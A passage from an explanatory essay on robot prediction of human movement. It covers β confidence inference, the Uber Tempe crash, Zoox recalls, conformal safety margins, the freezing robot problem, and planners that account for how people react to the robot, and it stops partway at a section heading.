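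The paper does not count the near misses in its trials, and it notes that people often adjusted their movements in response to the robot. The trials show that a robot can infer β quickly enough to drive among five people at walking pace, but without a comparison with a fixed β, they don't show how much the inference contributes to anyone's safety.

### The same low β for different reasons

Suppose three people each take a step west in the two-goal room. One is on a phone call and isn't heading anywhere. Another is walking to a window that isn't on the robot's list of goals. The third wants to reach B and is stepping around a puddle that the robot cannot see. The robot has the same evidence about all three, so it gives each the same 66 per cent probability of walking randomly and the same forecast.

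The caller may turn back at any moment, the person heading for the window will keep going west, and the one avoiding the puddle will soon turn north. An engineer who knew these reasons would also make a different repair in each case. The robot could wait until the caller moves off, add the window to its list of goals, or add the puddle to its map and leave the goals alone. It cannot work out which repair to make from a single number.

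The third environment in the 2018 experiment shows the drawback of this approach. People were walking purposefully back to their starting point, and a human observer could easily have predicted where they would be a second later. The robot, in the researchers' words, found them "irrational" and spread its forecast over the area around them. Assuming that people keep going in their current direction might have predicted that leg better. Random walking is a poor description of someone with an unlisted goal, and the robot uses it only because none of its other options fits the movement better.

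A wider forecast is often good enough when the person is a bystander, because the robot leaves her more room whether she is on the phone, avoiding a puddle or going to the window. A robot working for her would need to know which of these explained her movement. Researchers have also applied the estimate of β to users who push a robot's arm to correct its movements.

### High confidence in a wrong model

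The robot can also fail to notice that anything is wrong. Suppose the walker wants to reach a kiosk at (8, 0), directly beyond A, and the kiosk is not on the list. Her path runs through A, so her first four steps east are the same as those of someone who wants A. If the robot again starts with β at 1 and a 50 per cent probability of random walking, by the time she reaches A it has lowered that probability to 6 per cent and assigns 93 per cent to A.

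She then keeps walking. Her first step beyond A gives the robot no information, because the model rates all four directions as equally bad for someone already at A. The probability of random walking is only 39 per cent after three steps past A and reaches 68 per cent after the fourth. Smoothing would make it rise faster, but the robot had no evidence that its list was incomplete until she passed A.

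A high β therefore means that the model has predicted her well so far, but the model may still be wrong about what she wants. For a robot that only has to avoid her, this becomes a problem when her real objective and the inferred one lead to different steps, because the robot is then confident and may be planning to pass close to her. A mismatch can also lower β only if it affects something the model scores. The drone's model scores direction and distance, so β will still rise if she is walking straight to A but would hate to have a drone anywhere near her.

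### The Tempe crash

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road in Tempe. Its software relied on a list of goals rather than a Boltzmann model, and she did not fit the list. Uber changed the software later that year. The NTSB's final report describes in detail how the earlier version predicted where people would go.

The car's sensors tracked each object, and the software classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. The software then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of continuing along the lane. Objects in the "other" class got no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal either.

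The NTSB's report is more careful than the blunt statement about jaywalking pedestrians quoted in Fortune, which comes from documents the NTSB released two weeks before it adopted the report. According to the report, the software might still predict from a pedestrian's speed and direction that she would cross mid-block, as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It never classified this woman, who was pushing a bicycle, as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it also stopped using her earlier positions and started again as if she had just appeared.

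| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Along the left lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
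| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

All this time she was walking steadily across the road. No classification lasted much longer than a second. Even when one lasted long enough to build some history, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her to the right, and 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

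A classification that keeps changing is a sign that the model does not fit. A robot infers β by adding up such signs over several steps, and it works out each step by comparing the person's successive positions. Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and so lost the evidence that would have shown her moving sideways into the car's path. The smoothing in the 2018 drone also gives old observations less weight, but it does so gradually and affects only the belief about β. It is impossible to say whether inferring confidence would have prevented the crash, but it would at least have needed an unbroken track of her.

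Uber had to deal with false alarms, much as Lu and colleagues had to deal with excessive caution. Its software could mistake a harmless situation for an emergency, and the company did not want the car to brake hard or swerve unnecessarily. It therefore made the car delay braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. In Tempe, that delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact.

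Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators to handle jaywalkers, but its software did not include jaywalking as a possible goal for pedestrians. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

After the crash, Uber added crossing mid-block to the goals that the software could assign to a pedestrian, and it made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. When Uber simulated the crash with the new version, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself and already knew what the pedestrian would do. The added goal fixes this gap, but it doesn't help when a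 person does something else that isn't on the list.

The investigators could not establish the woman's reasons either. She may have failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or assumed that it would brake for her, and they thought drug use had possibly impaired her perception and judgement. They had 20 months, the car's data and its video recordings, so a robot that watches someone's feet for a few seconds is unlikely to do better.

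### Official records from 2025 and 2026

A more recent failure involved misplaced confidence about what a car would do. On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi operated by Amazon-owned Zoox collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. The car had approached slowly from the side. The robotaxi predicted that the car would continue forward, so it slowed and steered right, but the car stopped to let it pass (Carrier Management, 2025). Nobody was hurt. Zoox paused operations for several days, updated the software and recalled 270 vehicles.

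According to the company's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the cause was that the robotaxi, at speeds above 40 miles per hour, could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what another vehicle would do and then be unable to avoid hitting it. This is the manufacturer's account, not the result of an independent investigation. But it shows that a company running driverless vehicles on public roads has had to report overconfidence in a prediction, rather than a failure to detect the other car, as a safety defect.

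Zoox filed another recall in May 2025, for a fault closer to the lost history in Tempe. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the software could lose track of a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user right beside the vehicle. Zoox considered this highly unlikely while the vehicle was moving, so the danger arose mainly at or near a standstill. Inferring β would not help here, because the robot cannot estimate how well its model fits a person it is no longer tracking.

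The NTSB is also investigating a collision in Santa Monica, California, in which a driverless Waymo car struck a student on foot. She had got out of a car waiting in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, and the Waymo, travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked but still hit her. She reported minor injuries. The preliminary findings, as described in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), give no cause, so they do not show whether the car predicted her movement wrongly or could not see her in time.

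## Turning uncertain predictions into safe motion

A forecast gives the robot a probability for each patch of floor, but the robot still has to choose a path, and someone has to decide how much risk it may take. In their 2018 drone work, Fisac and colleagues search for the most efficient path, measured by distance and time, among those with at most a 1 per cent chance of collision. They leave the choice of limit to each system's designers or operators. A limit of zero would often ground the drone, because a forecast can give a small probability to much of the room.

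### Checking a path

The drone never follows its plan exactly. Its planner treats it as a point that can change direction instantly, but the real drone has to tilt before it can accelerate, and air currents push it about. An earlier method, FaSTrack (Fast and Safe Tracking), accounts for this before take-off by computing the largest gap that can open between the plan and the drone, for any path the planner might produce and any disturbance up to a set strength. It also supplies a controller that keeps the drone within that gap. For this drone, the gap is a box around its planned position, and the planner needs only the size of the box during flight.

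Suppose the box is 10 centimetres wide. The drone has to stay out of a 30-centimetre square around the person, so it could come too close if she is anywhere in a 40-centimetre square around its planned position. On a map with 10-centimetre cells, that square covers 16 cells. The planner adds up the probabilities that she will be in each cell at that moment. If each cell has a probability of 0.05 per cent, the total is 0.8 per cent and the planner accepts the point. If each has 0.1 per cent, the total is 1.6 per cent, and the planner rejects the point along with every path that runs through it. As the drone receives new measurements of the person, it updates the forecast and plans again.

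The method therefore assumes the worst case for the drone's flight, which engineers can analyse in advance, but uses probabilities for the person's movement. If those probabilities are right, the total is an upper bound on the chance of a collision at that moment.

### The risk of a whole path

The 1 per cent limit is meant to apply to the whole path. To check it exactly, the planner would have to consider every route the person might take, which is too slow for a drone in flight. Fisac and colleagues instead use the highest probability at any single moment:

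P(collision on the path) ≈ max over t of P(she is within reach at time t)

A path is at least as dangerous as its most dangerous moment, so this figure is a lower bound, and the true risk can be much higher. Suppose the drone flies past six gaps between tables, and each time there is a 0.9 per cent chance that she walks out of the gap it is passing. She can only come out of one of them, so the chances add up to 5.4 per cent. The planner uses only the maximum, 0.9 per cent, and accepts the path.

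The approximation would be exact if all six figures came from one route on which she stayed within reach of the drone the whole time. Fisac and colleagues argue that people move continuously, so if she is in the drone's way at one moment, she is more likely to be there at the next. They reject treating the moments as independent, which would give 5.3 per cent here, as unrealistic and too cautious. But someone walking at 1 metre per second crosses a 40-centimetre square in less than half a second, and the drone takes almost 15 seconds to cross the room. Two moments several seconds apart will often involve quite different routes.

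The researchers concede that their approximation errs "on the side of optimism", but argue that the drone never has to commit to a whole path. If a person turns towards a gap, the forecast changes and the drone can alter course before they meet. This is plausible when she is in plain view. If she walks straight at the drone, it needs 0.8 seconds to move 20 centimetres sideways, and she covers 80 centimetres in that time. The drone therefore has to recognise the danger when she is about a metre away. It would probably manage that in an open room, but not if she turned sharply at close range.

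Simulations in *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) support the reply. A vehicle shared a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles that behaved differently from those in the data used to set its safety margins. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, it often came too close to them. Replanning at every step reduced collisions, even when the obstacles strayed outside their predicted regions more often than they should have.

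Replanning makes the drone safer, but the 1 per cent is still better understood as a setting for how cautious the drone should be than as a limit on its chance of hitting someone during a flight. Each new plan can carry a collision risk of up to 1 per cent at its worst moment, and the planner never calculates the total. The 48 recorded walks are too few to measure it. Even if the drone had avoided a collision in all 48, that result would occur 62 per cent of the time with a true collision rate of 1 per cent per flight, and 9 per cent of the time with a rate of 5 per cent. The forecast probabilities may also be wrong, since inferring β makes the robot less sure of a bad model without correcting it.

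### Guarding against every movement

A worst-case planner uses an assumed top speed for the person, rather than probabilities, to work out everywhere she could be over the next few seconds. It then keeps the robot out of that region, which engineers call a *forward reachable tube*. The robot cannot hit her as long as she stays below the assumed speed and the robot always has somewhere safe to go.

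In the drone's room, this leaves almost no space to fly. After 1.5 seconds, a person who started in the middle could be anywhere in a circle of about 7 square metres, just over half the floor.

If the robot can assume that she will keep within 30 degrees of her predicted heading, the region she can reach in the same 1.5 seconds shrinks to about 1.2 square metres. But the robot then needs to widen the region when she departs from the prediction. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) describes a way to do this for cars. A neural network predicts how another driver will steer and accelerate, and the robot car divides the variance of that prediction by its model confidence, β. A β of 1 leaves the predicted range unchanged, and a β of 0.25 doubles it. Recomputing the tube after every change would take too long, so a second network,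 trained in advance, supplies the tube for any range.

In the main example, a driver makes a U-turn that the first network did not predict. The two cars crash if the robot car doesn't use the confidence estimate. With the estimate, the robot car detects the possible collision 2 seconds earlier and stops before the stop line.

The updated tube no longer covers everything the driver could physically do. Engineers exclude actions below a probability they choose, and they also choose the lowest value β can take. A driver who does something more extreme can still leave the protected region.

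### Setting the margin from past errors

*Conformal prediction* bases the size of the protected region on how wrong earlier forecasts were. Suppose an engineer has recordings of 19 people and a program that predicts where each of them will be one second later. She measures the distance between each predicted position and the true one, then sorts these errors from smallest to largest. To get a region that should contain the next person 90 per cent of the time, she takes the 18th error, say 40 centimetres. The robot draws a circle of that radius around the next person's predicted position and plans a path that stays clear of it, allowing for the size of both bodies.

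She takes the 18th because the new person's error, if it comes from the same source as the others, is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places when ranked with them. It will therefore be no larger than the 18th recorded error in 18 cases out of 20. With K recordings and an allowed failure rate of δ, she would take the error in place (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This works with any prediction program, though a bad one produces larger circles.

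The calculation requires *exchangeability*, which means that the errors would be just as probable in any other order. This condition fails if the crowd moves faster than the one in the recordings. Even when it holds, the 90 per cent is an average over people. If one pedestrian in ten runs, the circles could miss every runner and still contain 90 per cent of pedestrians.

A circle for one moment also doesn't solve the drone's earlier problem, because a path has many moments. Rahaman and colleagues take the largest error in each recording, across all moments and people, after scaling the errors so that forecasts further ahead don't dominate. They then rank these largest errors in the same way. The resulting regions contain people's actual positions throughout a run with the chosen probability, so the planner can bound the risk of the entire path. But the regions are larger, and the proof assumes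 that the planner finds a path through them at every step.

To allow for changed conditions, Rahaman and colleagues enlarge the regions further by an amount that depends on how different the new conditions might be. This kept their simulated vehicle at or above its 90 per cent target in all ten test environments. But the method needs an estimate of the size of the change, and the researchers acknowledge that this is impossible to make without any prior knowledge of the new setting.

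### Adjusting to a different crowd

The adaptive form of conformal prediction changes the radius as the robot goes along:

new radius = old radius + γ · (miss − α)

Here *miss* is 1 if the person ended up outside the circle and 0 if she was inside, α is the share of forecasts the engineer allows to miss, and γ sets how fast the radius changes. With α at 0.1 and γ at 10 centimetres, every miss adds 9 centimetres to the radius and every success removes 1. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the radius settles where about one forecast in ten fails. If people start to walk faster, misses become more frequent and the circle grows.

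This controls only the average over time, which Rahaman and colleagues criticise. Suppose the radius starts at 1 metre and shrinks to 10 centimetres over 90 correct forecasts in a quiet hall. Then someone runs past, and the robot misses ten times in a row while the radius grows back. The robot has met its 90 per cent target exactly, but its circles never contained the runner.

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs several copies of this rule with different values of γ and favours whichever has worked best recently. The robot learns to navigate by trial and error in simulation, with the circles as input. Training keeps its average intrusion into the circles near a set limit but does not forbid it from entering them, so even perfect circles would not guarantee that it avoids people.

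The tests placed 20 simulated people in a 12-by-12-metre area with a robot that had a top speed of 1 metre per second. The last column shows results for a robot with the same network but without the circles or the limit on intrusion.

| Simulated crowd | Success | Collisions | Success without circles or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.93% | 2.93% | 92.67% |
| One person in five can move at up to 2 metres per second | 87.17% | 12.75% | 74.19% |
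| People follow the social force model | 98.96% | 1.04% | 95.68% |
| People walk in groups | 94.13% | 5.71% | 71.07% |

The method helped in every setting, most of all with groups, but the collision rate still more than quadrupled when some people rushed. The social force crowd was also unfamiliar to the robot but was easier than the standard one. The method made the robot slower: it took 17.5 seconds to reach its goal in the standard crowd, compared with 12.9 without the circles or the limit. The researchers also drove a real robot among pedestrians outdoors but do not report its success rates.

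A later study shows how much these figures depend on the test. In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) ran Yao and colleagues' method in simulated crowds that crossed the robot's route, merged in front of it or changed speed partway through. The method succeeded in 71, 77 and 70 per cent of runs, respectively. At one moment in the crossing crowd, the circles contained only 52 per cent of the people, against a target of 90 per cent. The software also capped the size of the regions used for navigation, and Li and colleagues note that the cap removes the formal guarantee.

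Their own method replaces the circles with ellipses, because a circle has to grow in every direction to cover a forecast error that may lie mainly in one. At the same moment in the crossing crowd, the ellipses contained 74 per cent of the people and took up 60 per cent less floor on average. The ellipses, together with a change in training that penalised the worst runs more heavily, raised success to 78, 85 and 75 per cent. The robot still collided with someone in 13 to 24 per cent of runs. These results also come from simulation, and the paper reports no rates for its demonstration on a real robot.

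### A guarantee for a tenth of a second

In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) limit the average size of the errors that exceed the margin, rather than the number of misses. Their robot scores each situation by its squared distance from a person minus the square of a 1-metre safety distance, and it must not let the score fall too quickly towards zero. It has to predict the person's next movement to know how quickly the score will fall. *Conformal risk control* finds the smallest margin that keeps the average excess error in that calculation below a limit of 0.01. They compute such margins from simulated encounters and train a network to choose one for each new moment.

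They aimed for a 99 per cent probability of staying safe, but their theorem covers only a single time step, which lasted a tenth of a second in their head-on test. An 8-second encounter has 80 steps, so if failures were independent, a robot that met the target at every step would still have a 55 per cent chance of failing at least once.

In 100 simulated head-on encounters, the robot violated its safety constraint in 15 per cent of runs and hit the person in 2 per cent. In simulated crowds modelled on recordings of real pedestrians, it violated the constraint in 53.2 per cent of runs and collided in 3.0 per cent, compared with collisions in 38.8 per cent for a version without the margin. Gonzales and colleagues say the robot did not exactly meet the 99 per cent target, and attribute this to the network's imperfect choice of margins. The violation figures appear to count runs, while the target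 applies to steps, so it is hard to tell how far the robot fell short. Gonzales and colleagues also list distribution shift as a limitation, because the margins, the model of human behaviour and the network all depend on data collected beforehand.

Their comparison also shows that a robot can be too cautious to reach its goal. With one fixed margin, the robot never hit anyone in the head-on test, but it reached its goal in only 14 per cent of runs, compared with 78 per cent when the margin could change. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in an earlier planner that used adaptive conformal regions. With eight simulated pedestrians coming towards it, that planner succeeded in none of its ten runs and averaged 102 seconds, compared with 39 seconds for their own method.

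Guo and colleagues let the robot plan through the regions at a penalty, then check the plan against them before it moves. If the plan fails, the robot tries to slow down, turn or brake, and sometimes none of these passes the check either. Their guarantee includes such moments:

share of moments too close to someone ≤ α + share with no approved action + share with a person untracked + a term that shrinks over time

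If α is 10 per cent, and the robot has no approved action 5 per cent of the time and loses track of someone 2 per cent of the time, the long-run bound is the sum, 17 per cent. This guarantee is weak, but it accounts for situations that Rahaman and colleagues' proof assumes will not occur.

### Avoiding people without understanding them

None of these guarantees requires the robot to know what anyone wants. Yao and colleagues also tested their method with a predictor that uses no goals, preferences or θ. It assumes each person will keep walking at her current speed and in her current direction. The robot succeeded in 96.03 per cent of standard runs with this predictor and 96.93 per cent with a learned one. When some people rushed, the figures were 87.07 and 87.17 per cent. A worst-case planner needs even less information, only a top speed for people.

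If its predicted region is wide enough, a robot can therefore be physically safe around a person even when it is completely wrong about her objective, so its safety is not evidence that it has understood her.

Bystanders care about more than avoiding collisions. In the merging crowd, Li and colleagues' robot collided in 13 per cent of runs, compared with 20 per cent for Yao and colleagues' method. But it spent more of its time in places where people were about to walk, 6.1 per cent compared with 4.3, and passed slightly closer to them. The researchers describe this as a trade-off with comfort. If neither robot hit her, a pedestrian who dislikes having robots near her might reasonably prefer the one using Yao and colleagues' method.

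Conformal prediction is harder to apply to a user's objective than to a bystander's position, because the method has to compare each forecast with the truth. A robot can see where a person is a second after predicting it, but it never sees her objective. To rank a household robot's errors about 19 users, an engineer would first have to know what all 19 of them wanted.

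## When people change their behaviour because of the robot

The drone in the 2018 experiments assumes that the walker ignores it, so it can finish predicting her path before it starts planning its own. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) calls this design "predict-then-act" and finds it in nearly every pre-2010 study of robots navigating among people. That line of research began in the 1990s with robot tour guides in museums.

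Real pedestrians react to a robot by stepping aside, slowing down, stopping to look, or hurrying to get past first. A robot that ignores this may stop when people would have made room for it, or it may treat a step that someone took because of the robot as evidence of what that person wants.

### The freezing robot problem

In a dense crowd, a robot that predicts each person's path separately may calculate that every way forward is unsafe. It then stops or makes a long detour, even though people are walking through the same crowd without trouble. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, call this the *freezing robot problem*.

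Engineers tried to solve the problem by reducing uncertainty, because forecasts that spread over the whole floor leave the robot no room. They built better models of individual movement or capped how far the forecasts could spread. Trautman and Krause argue that the quality of the individual forecasts has little to do with the problem. Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), shows why, using the example of people who walk shoulder to shoulder.

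Suppose four people walk side by side down a corridor, with 60-centimetre gaps between them, towards a robot that needs 90 centimetres to pass. Even if the robot knows exactly which path each person would take in an empty corridor, it finds no gap wide enough. But it would fit if the two people beside one of the gaps each moved over by 15 centimetres, as people routinely do for one another.

The forecast in this example is perfect only if the robot isn't in the corridor. A forecast that included people's reactions would depend on the robot's path, which the robot doesn't choose until it has the forecast. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats this argument and its conclusion that a robot in a dense crowd needs a model of how people and robots cooperate to avoid collisions.

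Trautman's thesis describes a real case in which a robot hit the wall of a university cafeteria. The robot did not predict that anyone would make way for it, so it tried to go round the crowd along the edge of the room. Recorded tracks from the same scene show people passing between one another.

### Predicting people and the robot together

Trautman and Krause's remedy is to predict everyone's path at once, including the robot's own:

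P(all paths) ∝ ψ(all paths) · Π P(path of i | movements of i so far)

The product on the right multiplies the separate forecasts for each person and the robot. Each forecast is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole paths that can favour smooth ones. The factor ψ lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two people, or a person and the robot, come too close. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* defines ψ for one pair at one moment as 1 − exp(−d²/2γ), where d is the distance between them and γ sets how much room they leave.

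Suppose a woman and a robot are heading straight for each other. Judged separately, she has a 30 per cent chance of moving over and the robot 20 per cent. If neither moves over, they collide. If only one does, they pass half a metre apart, and if both do, a metre apart. With γ at 0.25 square metres, ψ is 0, 0.39 and 0.86 in the three cases.

| | Predicted separately | Predicted jointly |
|---|---|---|
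| Neither moves over | 56% | 0% |
| Only the robot moves over | 14% | 27% |
| Only she moves over | 24% | 47% |
| Both move over | 6% | 26% |

The robot picks the most probable combination and takes its own next step in it, then observes everyone again and repeats the calculation. Here, she moves over in the most probable combination, so the robot keeps going straight. Kretzschmar and colleagues' wheelchair worked in much the same way.

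The predicted chance that she moves over has risen from 30 to 73 per cent, although the robot has learned nothing new about her. The whole increase comes from the assumption, built into ψ, that she is as keen to avoid a collision as anyone else. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* acknowledges that ψ is generic and doesn't account for how flexible particular people are with one another. If she is looking at her phone, the forecast is badly wrong and the robot is still driving towards her.

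### 488 runs through a cafeteria

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested joint prediction in the Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to travel 6 metres between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Diners hardly noticed the first version, so the researchers enlarged it to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face. They collected 488 runs over about three months.

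A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, at which point an operator stopped the robot. The joint planners had a larger share of their runs in sparse crowds than the separate planner did. To adjust for this, the last column uses the paper's counts for each band of crowd density to estimate how often each planner would have been unsafe in the mix of crowds that the separate planner faced.

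| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prediction, several possible goals | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint prediction, one goal per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint prediction, several possible goals | 108 | 19% | 32% |

Trautman and colleagues report that the separate planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the best joint planner. After the adjustment, it was unsafe about twice as often. That is still a large difference, but some of the counts are small, with only five runs of the best joint planner in the two densest bands. The adjustment also weakens their claim that modelling cooperation matters more than modelling individuals, because adding several possible goals to the joint planner now accounts for a good part of its advantage.

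A simpler planner, which only drove straight ahead and slowed down for people, was never unsafe. But it stopped moving when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre, so the freezing predicted in theory also happened in practice. Human operators steering the robot by remote control did better than every autonomous planner at all densities.

Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and probably influenced the crowd. Under their definition of safety, the robot also gets credit for what people do, since a run counts as safe even if the diner is the one who gets out of the way. They explain the result in a similar way, saying that the robot prompted people to cooperate by moving into the crowd. One diner blocked the robot for fun. When it turned on the spot to look for a clear path, he kept moving to stay in front of it.

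### Choosing actions for the reactions they cause

A robot can also choose its own movement because of how someone will react to it. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed a car that does this. It first learns a human driver's objective through IRL. For each plan it considers, it then works out what she would do in response and scores the result by its own objective:

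best plan = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

Here x is the current state, u_R is the car's plan and R_R is the car's objective. The term u_H*(u_R) is the driver's best response to that plan, according to her own objective.

The car merges in front of the human driver because it expects her to brake, whereas a planner that treated her as a moving obstacle would merge behind her. In other tests, it blocked two lanes so that she would switch to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first. The planner produced these manoeuvres without a list of signals written by engineers. A user study by Sadigh and colleagues suggests that the car can bring about the changes it plans for. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the work, describes how the car also tests drivers. For example,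 it may inch forward at an intersection to find out how attentive someone is or how she drives. The paper reports that this worked significantly better than only watching.

A chapter in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes the calculation as a leader-follower game in which the car moves first and the person responds. It reports driving that is more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer". The weakness is assuming that the person will follow. Suppose the car gains 5 points by merging in front if she brakes, loses 1,000 if she doesn't, and scores 0 by merging behind. Merging in front is worthwhile only if the chance that she brakes is above 99.5 per cent, but a planner that considers only her best response treats her braking as certain.

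Bajcsy describes a car that checks this assumption while it drives. As the car merges into a roundabout, it infers whether the other driver is responding to it. If she seems to be making room, it shrinks the set of situations it treats as dangerous. When her behaviour no longer fits the model, it goes back to the full set. In one simulation, a version without this check failed to notice the mismatch and crashed.

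Sadigh and colleagues' car may infer the driver's objective perfectly and still not serve it. It infers that she wants to avoid a crash and uses this to make her brake. The formula gives no weight to her inconvenience unless the engineers include it in R_R. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) includes it, and the resulting car leaves the driver more space when it merges.

### When stepping aside looks like a preference

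Suppose a household robot meets its user in a hallway. The robot is slow to turn, so she walks round through the kitchen, which adds a metre to her route. The robot is trying to learn how much she minds walking further. It considers two possible penalties for each extra metre, 3 points and half a point, and starts by treating them as equally likely. Like the drone, it leaves itself out of its model of her, so it assumes she could have taken the direct route.

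With β at 1, someone who minds the extra metre would take the longer route 5 per cent of the time, and someone who hardly minds would take it 38 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule raises the robot's belief that she hardly minds to 89 per cent. If the robot also inferred β, allowing it to be 0 or 1 as in the earlier examples, it would be less confident, at 62 per cent, but would still favour the wrong conclusion.

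The robot was standing on the direct route. If its model included this and deducted 20 points for walking into the robot, both kinds of person would take the longer route almost every time. The robot's belief would stay at 50 per cent, because her detour would give no evidence about how much she minds the distance.

The error also leads the robot to create more evidence that seems to support it. Suppose that giving way would cost the robot 1 point, and that it gives way only if it expects walking round to cost her more. At even odds her expected cost is 1.75 points, so the robot would give way if it were quick enough. After the first encounter it estimates her cost at 0.78 points, so it keeps going. She has to walk round again, and the robot's belief that she hardly minds rises to 98 per cent.

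A robot that makes this mistake about bystanders pushes through crowds. If it makes the same mistake about its user, its other work is affected too, and it may start leaving furniture in the hallway.

She could have several reasons for walking round. She may prefer the kitchen route anyway. She may be complying, meaning the robot kept coming and she saw no better option. She may be courteous and accept a small inconvenience to let it work, or she may be afraid that it will hit her. The robot records the same path in each case, so it needs other observations to tell them apart. This table shows what each reason would lead her to do in two simple tests.

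| Why she walked round | If the robot is not there | If the robot stops and leaves her room |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the longer route | Longer route | Longer route |
| Compliance | Direct route | Direct route |
| Courtesy | Direct route | Possibly the longer route |
| Fear | Direct route | Possibly the longer route |

The most useful data for learning whether a person likes the kitchen route for its own sake, or takes it because of the robot, are the paths she walks when the robot is in another room. The robot can then stop to let her pass, to test whether she was giving way to it. Neither test reliably separates courtesy from fear. It might help to watch whether she leaves more room when the robot moves faster, though she could do that out of prudence. The robot could also ask her, since she is probably the only one who knows, but if she steps aside out of politeness, she may also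 be too polite to complain.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* offers some evidence that courtesy affects how people move. The study applied IRL to recordings of real drivers, with and without a term for the inconvenience a driver causes others. Including the term produced paths significantly closer to the real ones. Without it, the same driving would have to be explained by the driver's preferences about her own journey. The result can't show why drivers made room, though, since a driver who fears a collision also leaves more space.

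### A new policy makes the old data out of date

The hallway robot changed its policy because of what its user did, and the new policy then changed what she did next. This kind of feedback also undermines safety checks, because a conformal margin holds only if the next person behaves like the people in the recordings. If those people crossed in front of a slow car, the recordings don't show how far someone will stray from her predicted path when the car speeds up. An engineer can record new data with the faster car, but the new data will change the margin, which will change how the car drives.

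Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Their solution is to change the policy in limited steps and add a margin for the reaction that each step could cause. The car starts with a protected region around the pedestrian's predicted path that is large enough to be safe. It drives with that policy many times, and the researchers measure the radius that would have contained the chosen share of pedestrians. They then set the next radius as follows:

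new radius = measured radius + κ · |new radius − old radius|

The number κ is the most that pedestrians' paths can shift, in metres, for each metre of change in the radius. The new radius appears on both sides of the equation because changing the radius more also changes the driving more, which requires a bigger allowance. When the measured radius is smaller than the old one, the solution is (measured + κ · old) / (1 + κ).

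Suppose the old radius is 2 metres, the measurements give a radius of 0.8 metres, and κ is 0.25. The new radius is then 1.04 metres. The extra 24 centimetres allow for people reacting to a car that now drives closer to them. The researchers measure again while the car drives with the new radius, and the radius can then shrink further.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated car and pedestrian, with a target of 90 per cent. The pedestrian moved away from the car, but they deliberately left this out of the program that predicted her path. With the allowance, the radius settled at about 0.78 metres and the regions met the target throughout. When they used the newly measured radius without the allowance, the share of pedestrians inside the region fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had stopped changing. A fixed radius of about 0.54 metres also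 failed almost completely.

These are failures of prediction, and some may have been harmless, because this pedestrian leaves the predicted region by moving away from the car. In the second test, with a simulated drone among five others, the drone's radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1, and the drone made better progress towards its goal. But it had no collisions under any method, including those without the allowance. The researchers attribute this to the other drones, which had learned to avoid collisions in training.

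Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that each round is safe with high probability if κ is correct and below 1. Their proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below one third. The radius also settled in their drone test, but the proof doesn't cover that result because they used a κ of 0.6.

Finding κ for real people is harder. The proof assumes that a small change in the car's driving causes only a small change in what a pedestrian does. That is reasonable for how far she leans away from a passing car, but it can fail when she decides whether to cross. If she crosses in front of a car doing 20 kilometres an hour but waits for one doing 21, a tiny change in speed changes her position by the width of the road. The researchers, who tested no real pedestrians, suggest estimating this sensitivity from data, but data from cautious driving may include no pedestrians who were close to changing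 their minds.

### Crowds that do not make room

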